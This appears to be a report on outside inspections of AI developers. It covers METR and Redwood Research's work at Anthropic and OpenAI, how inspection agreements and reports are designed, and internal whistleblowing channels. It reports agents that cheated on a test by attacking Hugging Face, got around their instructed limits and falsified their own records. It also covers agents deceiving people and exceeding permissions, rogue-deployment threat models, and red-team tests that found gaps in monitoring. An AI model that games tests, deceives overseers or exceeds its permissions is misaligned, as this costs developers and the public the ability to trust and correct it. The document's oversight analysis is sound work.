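Other fields let outsiders examine confidential material without taking it away. In American patent cases, lawyers may read the opposing side's source code on a secured computer at the offices of that side's lawyers. They cannot take copies, and every visit is logged. Companies negotiating a merger put sensitive files in a "clean room", which records who opens them. An AI developer could give inspectors laptops that it manages, limit their accounts to the systems in scope, and screen any material before it leaves the building.

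Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. The count suggests that the precautions are reasonable, although it was not about AI inspectors.

The same precautions can weaken an inspection. Managers can learn what the inspectors suspect by reading their notes or seeing which files they open. An outside law firm could hold the notes and release them only under agreed conditions. The company could also restrict the activity logs to security staff with no connection to the subject of the inspection.

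A court can demand an inspector's papers despite these precautions. In 2020, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest that inspectors agree to tell the company about any such demand, unless the law forbids it, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. Neither step guarantees secrecy. A law firm may offer more protection, because legal privilege covers some communications between lawyers and their clients. However, a company that publishes privileged findings may lose the privilege.

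If an inspection report shows that managers knew about a danger and did nothing, it could help a victim prove negligence. This gives developers a reason not to volunteer for inspections, since refusing them keeps such reports from being written.

The agreement can also include a safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue inspectors for honest work within the agreed scope.

### Who controls the report

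An agreement can call for no public report, a bare statement that an inspection took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the evidence. The bare statement is the most likely to give false reassurance.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every three months, covering the scope, the evidence, the limits on the inspectors' access and any recommendations the company had not yet carried out. The company would publish a reply with a timetable and its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report only to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, while the public would get a summary the auditor had confirmed was fair. A summary is quicker to clear for publication and less likely to help a hacker, but outside experts cannot check the reasoning behind it. For claims about procedure, such as the sample claim, the evidence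 is mostly dates and approvals, so publishing a detailed report would add little risk.

The inspectors should have the final say over the report's text. The company can have a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions, and the report can record any remaining disagreements.

Amodei has proposed letting developers redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The commercial exception is the easiest to abuse, since almost any embarrassing fact could drive customers away. An agreement could limit this exception to information a competitor could use. Charnock and colleagues also want inspectors to state whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

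Earlier agreements favoured the companies more. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from METR and Redwood's report, except an agreed description of the inspection's scope and terms. In a report on several developers, METR removed some context without marking every omission.

Some companies may ask for an exit clause, which would let them block publication of the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the inspection. This could persuade a hesitant company to try an inspection, but companies would block the unfavorable reports, and most readers would not know to be suspicious. Charnock and colleagues discuss exit clauses as an option but conclude that developers should guarantee not to block publication. If a first pilot needs such a clause, the company should at least have to announce the inspection before it begins, so that a missing report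 is easy to notice.

### Taking a serious concern higher

Some findings are too urgent for a quarterly report. Charnock and colleagues recommend that inspectors take their findings to a named senior employee who is accountable for the company's response, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. If that person does not respond adequately, or the problem is especially serious, the inspectors would go to the board or another oversight body, which could be the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI or the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic. If the company's own oversight failed, they would go to a government, though the paper acknowledges that this may be hard to arrange while inspections are voluntary.

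The paper does not define how serious a concern must be at each stage. An agreement should define this, or the inspectors may have to argue about the threshold during an emergency. For example, it could require that the safety lead hear within a day about any model that acts outside its permitted environment, and that the board hear about any false statement to the inspectors. For an imminent catastrophic risk, the 72-hour deadline in the proposed FRONTIER Act would be a reasonable limit for telling the government.

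The company should also decide in advance what it will stop doing if it fails the inspection. Homewood and colleagues describe three options: carry on as before, delay certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. The second option seems best. Carrying on as before gives the company little reason to fix anything quickly, while requiring compliance everywhere gives it a strong reason to press inspectors to overlook lapses as small as a missing signature.

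Inspectors may disagree with their employer about how to handle a finding. The agreement should therefore preserve any legal right they have to report a serious danger themselves, and its confidentiality terms should exempt such reports.

### Objections to constant, employee-level access

Charnock and colleagues urge developers to start now and expect the benefits to substantially outweigh the risks. That expectation is mostly a judgement, since they had only two short inspections to go on.

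The most immediate objection is the shortage of inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each plant. Two at each of six AI developers would take up about a quarter of METR's staff, not counting the people needed to test models and write reports. The work can also grow quickly. METR and Redwood's analysis at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of AI computing, although a developer could easily afford to provide that.

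Familiarity is also a bigger problem when inspectors are on site continuously than when they make short visits. Besides rotating the people on site, the inspectors' organisation could have colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings.

Employees may write less frankly once outsiders can read their chat channels. If they move difficult conversations to the phone, the company's own safety staff may miss them too, and the inspection will have made the company slightly less safe. Inspectors could read only the channels about safety work and rely on private interviews for the rest. That would protect ordinary conversation, but staff could then hide a problem in the channels inspectors don't read.

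Tests of security controls are the most sensitive part of the plan, because an inspector who finds a way out of a sandbox has learned something a hacker would pay for. According to the paper, no embedded assessment was known to have tried this at the time of publication, and it was unclear how one would work. A company could start by giving inspectors a copy of the sandbox, although the copy may lack an important flaw present in the original.

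These are good reasons to phase in access, starting with monitoring, where inspectors already have some experience. But short visits are inadequate in the long term, because a developer can put a new model into internal use the day after the inspectors leave.

### Testing the claim

Before the inspection begins, the inspector and the company have to agree on what "no model was used internally before its risk assessment was signed off" means. A company cannot assess a model without running it, so the claim has to exempt the tests that the assessment requires. But the breaches of 2026 happened during tests of this kind. A sensible definition would exempt only tests in an approved sandbox, and would require a shorter assessment before dangerous tests. "Model" should include versions saved during training or retrained by staff for a special task. Otherwise the company could call an unassessed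 model a minor variant of an assessed one. "Signed off" should mean that a named person approved that particular version in writing.

Suppose the agreement covers every model from the past six months, at AAL-2. The inspectors have up to six weeks on site and can return whenever the company puts a new model into internal use. They read the records on company laptops and cannot take copies away. The company has promised to preserve its logs.

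| Record | What the inspectors would learn | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model storage and computing records | Which models existed | A model, or a large block of computing time, that is missing from the company's list |
| Logs of the service through which staff use models | When staff first used each model, and for what | Ordinary work before the approval |
| The approval system, including its edit history | Who approved each version, and when | A backdated approval, or one that came before the assessment was complete |
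| Digital fingerprints of the model files | Whether staff used the version that the company had assessed | Fingerprints that do not match |
| Exemptions, permission changes and incident reports | Whether anyone went around the procedure | An exemption that let staff start early |

The inspectors would interview the person who signs the approvals, the engineers who switch models on, and the researchers and programmers who usually get new models first. Before showing the programmers any dates, the inspectors should ask them when they started using each model. The engineers could demonstrate what happens when someone tries to switch on an unapproved model, and explain whether anyone can run a model outside the usual service. The person who signs the approvals could describe the last time somebody asked for a faster one.

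One clear case would refute a developer's claim that its staff don't use a model until the safety lead approves it. Suppose the safety lead approved a model on March 12, but the logs show that an engineer used it to write code on March 10. The inspectors would first rule out innocent explanations, such as a wrong clock, an exempt test or a different model with a similar name. If none of these applies, the claim is false, even if the model was harmless and the assessment found nothing wrong.

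Without the log, the inspectors could not confirm the claim for that model, though its absence would not refute the claim. If the company had deleted the log after promising to preserve it, the inspectors should infer that the log would have counted against the company.

The inspectors would tell the safety lead about the March 10 case the same day. If they found that someone had backdated the approval, they would report it directly to the board, because the safety lead might be responsible. They would need to tell a government only if the model was dangerous and the board had failed to act. In the public report, the company could redact the model's name and what the engineer was building, but not the two-day gap. The inspectors should keep evidence from the logs separate from any guesses about motives, because their notes could end up in court.

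Even if the inspectors found no early use, they could not endorse the claim as the company worded it. They could write that every model they identified from those six months had an approval before its first recorded use. That sentence would not cover a model the company had trained in secret and kept out of the logs. To rule out such a model, they would have to account for the company's computing power as thoroughly as AAL-3 requires.

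## What the first inspections inside AI companies did and found

Most of what the public knows about inspections inside AI developers comes from METR. It began in 2025 by reviewing a report Anthropic wrote about its own models, and by October 2026 six METR staff had laptops and office space at the company. METR could not publish everything it learned, and it has admitted that its need to stay on good terms with developers affected how it wrote some of its reports.

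| Inspection | Inspectors and time | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports, October 2025 to November 2026 | METR, mostly from documents, written answers and interviews | The risks were low, but Anthropic had not argued one of its conclusions well enough |
| Internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | METR, over four weeks | AI agents could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation, but not one that would survive a serious effort to stop it |
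| Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, March 2026 | One person from METR, three weeks | The monitoring had weaknesses that Anthropic did not know about |
| The Hugging Face attack, July to August 2026 | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, six days at OpenAI | About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how to cheat on a test |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, published October 2026 | One person each from METR and Redwood, three weeks | Much the same as at Anthropic |
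| The speed of Anthropic's research, August to October 2026 | The equivalent of two and a half METR staff, eleven weeks | Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before |

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first one that METR reviewed, in October 2025, was about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For example, a model might sabotage safety research by deliberately doing poor work, or tamper with its successor's training data.

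Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, sample data from its tests and a critique by one of its own teams. METR also interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that the report's argument depended on. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Other inspectors should ask the same question. It takes a minute, although a company can only disclose the complaints that reached it.

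METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliably monitoring would catch a model with bad intentions. Anthropic withheld some details of how it trains its models and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR had read both versions and considered the redactions justified. It could not publish Anthropic's answers about the assumptions.

Anthropic fixed many of the problems before the report came out. METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier draft, and three significant and nine minor issues in the final version. Fixing mistakes early is good, but it keeps readers from seeing how careful the company was before an outsider looked. METR solved this problem in 2026 by starting to publish separate reviews of the original and revised versions.

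In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found its presentation of the evidence mostly clear. The full review also used METR's own measurements of the model, so it did not rely entirely on what Anthropic supplied.

Those measurements became more important in May, when METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one person's blank answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research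 well before it could do all of the work.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model could not do the research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. METR's second review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), anticipated Anthropic's revisions to the section but still called the support for the conclusion inadequate.

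The flawed method matters even though Anthropic reached the right answer. Anthropic will presumably make a similar argument about each new model, and at some point the answer will change. A weak survey could then miss the change. The question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research came up again in its August report, and by then the answer was much less reassuring.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also had the power to ask for an outside review of the August report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power and urged it to do so next time. METR reviewed parts of the report, but at Anthropic's invitation.

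### Four companies at once

A reviewer who starts from a company's report mostly checks the dangers the company chose to write about. For its next project, METR chose its own question and asked four companies whether their AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without any human knowing about or permitting it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which confidential details METR could make public. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026.

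METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very robust. Its *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. The agents were good at software projects whose results were easy to check, including some that would have taken an expert weeks, but much worse at stealth and strategy. When a task was hard, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish it, but outside artificial scenarios METR knew of no extreme attempt to gain lasting power.

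METR also expected the danger to grow substantially within months. Seven weeks after the report came out, OpenAI's agents set up their message board. They were working together in a way that no human had approved, though they were not quite a rogue deployment, since OpenAI had started them. METR's warning was good, but it did not prevent the attack, even though OpenAI had taken part in the study.

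The four companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But until a company approved its confidential information for publication, it could leave the study without outsiders knowing, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

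METR acknowledged that this affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant. Any careful author might do the same, but METR also needed the companies' goodwill. It stood by its conclusions, planned a similar study for late 2026, and hoped future studies would have clearer standards for disclosure.

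### Testing the monitoring

In March 2026, METR's David Rein tested Anthropic's monitoring at the suggestion of an Anthropic employee, aiming to find flaws before a misbehaving model could. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems, and its staff answered his questions throughout, according to METR (2026).

Later in the year, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, and METR published the results on October 22. Both exercises found several previously unidentified weaknesses in monitoring.

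At Anthropic, METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in the company's sabotage report. It also thought it would have been very hard for the models of the time to do what Rein did, because a company can read a model's reasoning while it plans an attack, whereas Rein's notes were private. These judgments are reassuring about those models but less so about later ones, especially if they learn to do more without writing down their reasoning.

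Anthropic had fixed some of the weaknesses by late March. METR revealed some of its findings only in May, in the Frontier Risk Report, which is a reasonable delay for security flaws. Anthropic also received recorded examples of hidden attacks and a small set of test problems, which it can use to check whether its monitoring is improving.

Two inspections are a small sample, but both companies are among the most advanced in the field, and in each case one or two people found new flaws in less than a month. Other developers should probably assume that their own monitoring has similar flaws until an outsider has inspected it.

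Rein's visit also shows that what an inspector finds depends heavily on where they look. Rein had been testing Anthropic's internal monitoring, but the first of the company's three breaches, which came within weeks of the visit, began in an outside firm's test environment.

### Six days at OpenAI

On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, METR published a list of questions that an outside investigation of such an incident should answer. METR and OpenAI reached an agreement the next day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research started work at OpenAI that evening.

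The agreement covered seven questions. Six resembled questions from METR's list, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide it. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed. The agreement left out three topics from METR's list: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents.

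The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation. The official period began on June 26, so it included the day OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the test continue. But none of the seven questions was about that decision, and nearly all the records the investigators read were from July 7 or later.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in, so they were a poor sample of how ordinary participants behaved. After the investigators described the limits of the data in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. To check whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written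 each one. They estimated that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other inspectors could use this method whenever a company selects the evidence.

The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI said that its own researchers, like the investigators, could no longer run the main model involved in the attack.

METR found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked. The agents' instructions clearly limited which methods they could use, and the agents discussed these limits at length while trying to get around them. The investigators found that some agents also experimented with falsifying their own records,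 but only on a small scale.

The investigators could not have read all this material themselves in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They gave much of the reading to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, an awkward choice because about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running the same model. The assistants made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR saw no sign that the assistants had lied, but could not rule it out.

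The report's count of participants is probably about right, because the investigators could check it against the messages. Its account of what the agents were thinking is less certain, because the investigators often had to rely on a summary.

OpenAI also used its right to redact the report. The private version had more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. METR said that, apart from the redactions it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

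METR added that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced its decisions about drafting and redactions. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was also posted, wrote that the report "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", arguing that OpenAI could redact what it disliked and could refuse access next time if it was unhappy with the result.

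The commenter is right about the pressure but overstates OpenAI's control over the result. If OpenAI had controlled it, the company would hardly have let investigators come back twice with better data after they had pointed out gaps. The report also describes behaviour deeply embarrassing for OpenAI. The company's influence is more evident in what the investigators never got to examine.

OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day that METR and Redwood published their 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI acknowledged that the outside assessment had informed its analysis. The outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had not checked its claims.

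### The promises of September 2026

On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI developers to slow down. In it he said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, so outsiders could check whether it was following its own safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea, as Charnock and colleagues note, but did not make the same commitment.

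Turning the promises into contracts was harder. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks explained that the same information can be both a valuable secret and important evidence about risk. Reuters later reported, in a story NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On October 14, METR proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions.

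A day later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a six-person METR team employee-like access. The team had company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are off limits.

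Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was redacted. These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI that summer.

Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has the highest. At the lowest level, an evaluator examines a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started at this level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, which has an unusually good reason to care how developers contain their models.

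Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, though it pays Faculty directly.

Security specialists disagreed about how much the METR team could achieve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the announcement "the best news I've seen all week". Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that the team would spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents (both quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Krell compared the team unfavourably with the groups of examiners at large banks, an analogy Anthropic itself had used. He is right that six people will leave much unexamined. But the team has twice as many people as the OpenAI investigation and does not have to leave after six days, so it can at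 least follow up on what it finds.

Anthropic had also offered METR wide access in September to investigate the three breaches from Anthropic's own hacking tests. METR's list of publications up to November 5 includes no report on that inquiry. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report METR published that day was about a different subject.

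### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR had started work on that report in August, before Amodei's essay. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems increasingly build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

METR's inspection of Anthropic lasted from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and test scores, including scores for unreleased models.

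METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear measure of success. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Its main evidence was a combined score across many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). That ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but stressed its uncertainty.

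Other evidence came from a survey, in which employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The test scores deserve more weight, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a similar survey.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Most readers therefore could not judge that evidence. METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

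Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, conceded that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). This is a good argument, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, because the same details would help its competitors. At present, Anthropic decides what to redact, and METR can only say that it disagrees. Someone with no stake in Anthropic's sales could settle whether a particular detail was really dangerous to publish.

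METR published a second document on November 5, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It may be the best example so far of what access can achieve. Anthropic had written in the public version of its August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was only just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

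METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was not false, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic's safety framework uses as an early warning. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic had, on her reading of the framework, crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

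An outsider who had only the public report would have had no reason to doubt that sentence. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including how it measured up against its safety framework. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so the findings would soon matter to investors too.

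### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16. Staff from four AI safety and research organisations, including Apollo Research, would become "embedded assessors". Some would study how to prevent models from misbehaving, and others would study how to detect misbehaviour. They would see some internal models and training processes and could publish their findings after OpenAI redacted confidential information.

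| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Six people from METR, plus other evaluators with less access | Staff from four organisations |
| Conversations with employees | METR may talk to staff much as a colleague would | Assessors talk to pre-approved employees, and only two of the four organisations seem to have this right |
| Systems | Tools on a par with those of the company's risk-assessment teams | Some internal models and training processes, but no internal messaging |
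| Publication | METR needs no approval, and redactions must fit narrow categories | OpenAI redacts confidential information first |

Critics quickly compared this with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had a very narrow scope and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. "Imagine being an 'employee'" on those terms, she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation until the company dismissed him, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly.

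Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts an assessor, the assessor must bring in OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance. An engineer worried about a manager's decision would therefore have to let the company know about the conversation first, and many would decide not to have it. This restriction on conversations is the most damaging of the restrictions for a programme that is supposed to find problems the company has missed.

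OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and can use a set process to get a statement from the company about something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

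Parts of this reply are fair. Access to sensitive models is valuable, four organisations can bring more kinds of expertise than one, and a company can widen a cautious programme later. But the lack of standards does not explain why OpenAI chose such narrow terms, because Anthropic had published broader ones a month earlier. The process for informal information helps assessors only after they have heard something, so it does nothing for employees who stayed silent.

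### What companies have agreed to without a law

Companies have agreed to more scrutiny than a sceptic might have predicted. Within a year, METR went from reading Anthropic's documents to working in its offices. It published conclusions that Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have preferred to keep private, but the companies kept inviting it back. Anthropic also fixed flaws in its reports and monitoring because of METR's work, without a regulator requiring it to.

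The inspections have revealed more about the companies' technology than about their managers' decisions, which the companies have been much less willing to let outsiders examine. Inspectors have tested models, attacked monitoring systems and measured the pace of research, but METR and Redwood could not examine OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack.

The public has not always learned more when inspectors were given deeper access. Anthropic made only small redactions to its 2025 sabotage report, but a year later, when METR saw far more, the company redacted most of the best evidence. When that happens, the public has to rely on the inspectors' judgement, so it matters a great deal whether inspectors feel free to exercise it.

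METR has been unusually open about the pressure it is under. A commenter on the Frontier Risk Report described the problem well: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

Because inspections depend on a company's consent, each company can also decide what its own promise meant. Altman had offered "employee-like access" in a tweet, so when OpenAI settled on something narrower, its critics could complain but had no binding commitment to enforce.

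## Building an internal channel for safety concerns

Employees whose contact with outside assessors is restricted, as at OpenAI, can still raise problems internally, and most people start there. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, reports that almost all of them tried an official channel without success before going to the press or legislators.

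A developer usually gets the first chance to fix a problem. To use that chance, it needs a procedure for getting an employee's warning to someone who can stop the work, without exposing the employee.

Suppose an engineer discovers that the company's monitoring tool ignores one kind of hacking test, although the company promised in its safety framework to monitor all of them. The tests are running, and the engineer's manager says they cannot wait.

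### Making a report

The company first has to decide who may report. Contractors, suppliers and former staff can notice problems, just as employees can. Irregular's staff, for example, might have spotted the open internet connection in its test environments before anyone at the developers did. Under its current policy, OpenAI (2026) accepts reports from contractors but asks them to tell their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. That employer may hesitate to pass on bad news about a valued client. If contractors never report anything, or their concerns first appear in a newspaper, the channel may be putting them off. The company can't detect this by counting rejected reports, because people who are put off don't submit any.

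The company also has to decide what people may report. Many dangers in AI development break no law, so if the channel accepts only violations, the staff who run it will close reports about those dangers as mere disagreements. A reviewer can detect this by reading the staff's reasons for closing cases.

Protecting a reporter's anonymity takes more than leaving out their name. An outside provider should run the reporting site and keep no record of the reporter's device. Investigators should be able to ask questions through a private mailbox without learning who is answering. The content of a report can also identify the reporter. If only four people know that a monitor ignores certain tests, their manager can guess who reported it. Whoever receives the report should therefore ask the reporter which details could identify them before passing it on, and investigators can request the logs of ten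 tests instead of one to hide which test was reported. The protection has failed if managers start asking who complained. A rising share of anonymous reports is a less obvious sign, since it may mean that staff have become afraid to use their names.

The reporter then needs to know that a person has read the message. An automatic receipt does not prove this, so a person should reply and say when the reporter will hear more. Companies that send only an automatic receipt tend to get the same report twice, and their records show that weeks pass between the receipt and an investigator's first question.

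Somebody must also decide within hours whether the work has to stop. The decision depends on whether harm could occur before an ordinary investigation ends, and whether the company could undo that harm. The engineer's report is urgent on both counts, because a model that escapes may break into someone else's servers. Whoever sorts the reports needs the authority to pause the tests, or a way to reach someone at any hour who does. At OpenAI, only about two weeks passed between the alert of June 27 and the main attack on Hugging Face.

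Sorting reports often fails because companies sort them only by subject, sending harassment to HR and fraud to the lawyers. A report about a dangerous test can then wait in the same queue as one about an old expenses claim. This will be visible in the case records, where urgent reports will have taken as long to handle as the rest.

### From investigation to appeal

The investigator should not answer to anyone whose decision is in question. In the engineer's case, that rules out people who work for the manager or the head of testing, and probably anyone whose bonus depends on the model's launch. Those people may include everyone who understands the monitoring tool, so the company needs an expert from another team or an outside specialist under a standing contract.

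Lawyers are a common but awkward choice for handling safety concerns, because the legal department has to protect the company and would help defend it if the engineer who raised the concern later sued. Many developers have not said which executive is responsible for risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve safety frameworks and found that only Anthropic's described a dedicated risk executive in detail. An investigation has probably failed if it ended before anyone read the logs or questioned the engineer.

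After an investigation, the company should tell the person who raised the concern what the investigator found and what it will change, or why it will change nothing. It may have to keep a manager's discipline private, but it can still confirm, for example, that a monitor now covers tests it used to miss. Companies often reply only that they have taken the matter seriously. The person then cannot tell whether the company investigated thoroughly or shelved the report, and may file again or take the concern outside the company.

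If an engineer thinks the company's answer to a safety report is wrong, the appeal should go to a board committee that has no executives on it and can hire its own expert. The appeal is worth little if the only summary the committee reads was written by the executives whose decision is in dispute. An inspector could check for this in the committee's papers. A company that has rejected many safety reports and never received an appeal should find out whether its staff know they can make one.

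Publishing statistics lets outsiders judge the whole procedure. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the AI Whistleblower Initiative says it wants companies to track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied the reporters were. A large company can hide its AI safety reports by combining them with complaints about expenses in one total, while a small company can expose a reporter by publishing too much detail. Counting safety reports separately, but in ranges such as "one to five", would reduce both problems.

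### What California and the EU require

Since January 2026, California's *SB 53* has required large developers to have an internal process for certain employees to report anonymously. The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The engineer's report would qualify, because a large developer violates SB 53 if it breaks its own framework.

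The company must update the reporter every month on the investigation and on what it has done in response, as Kodama and Chen explain. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. National Law Review notes an exception for any officer or director accused in a report.

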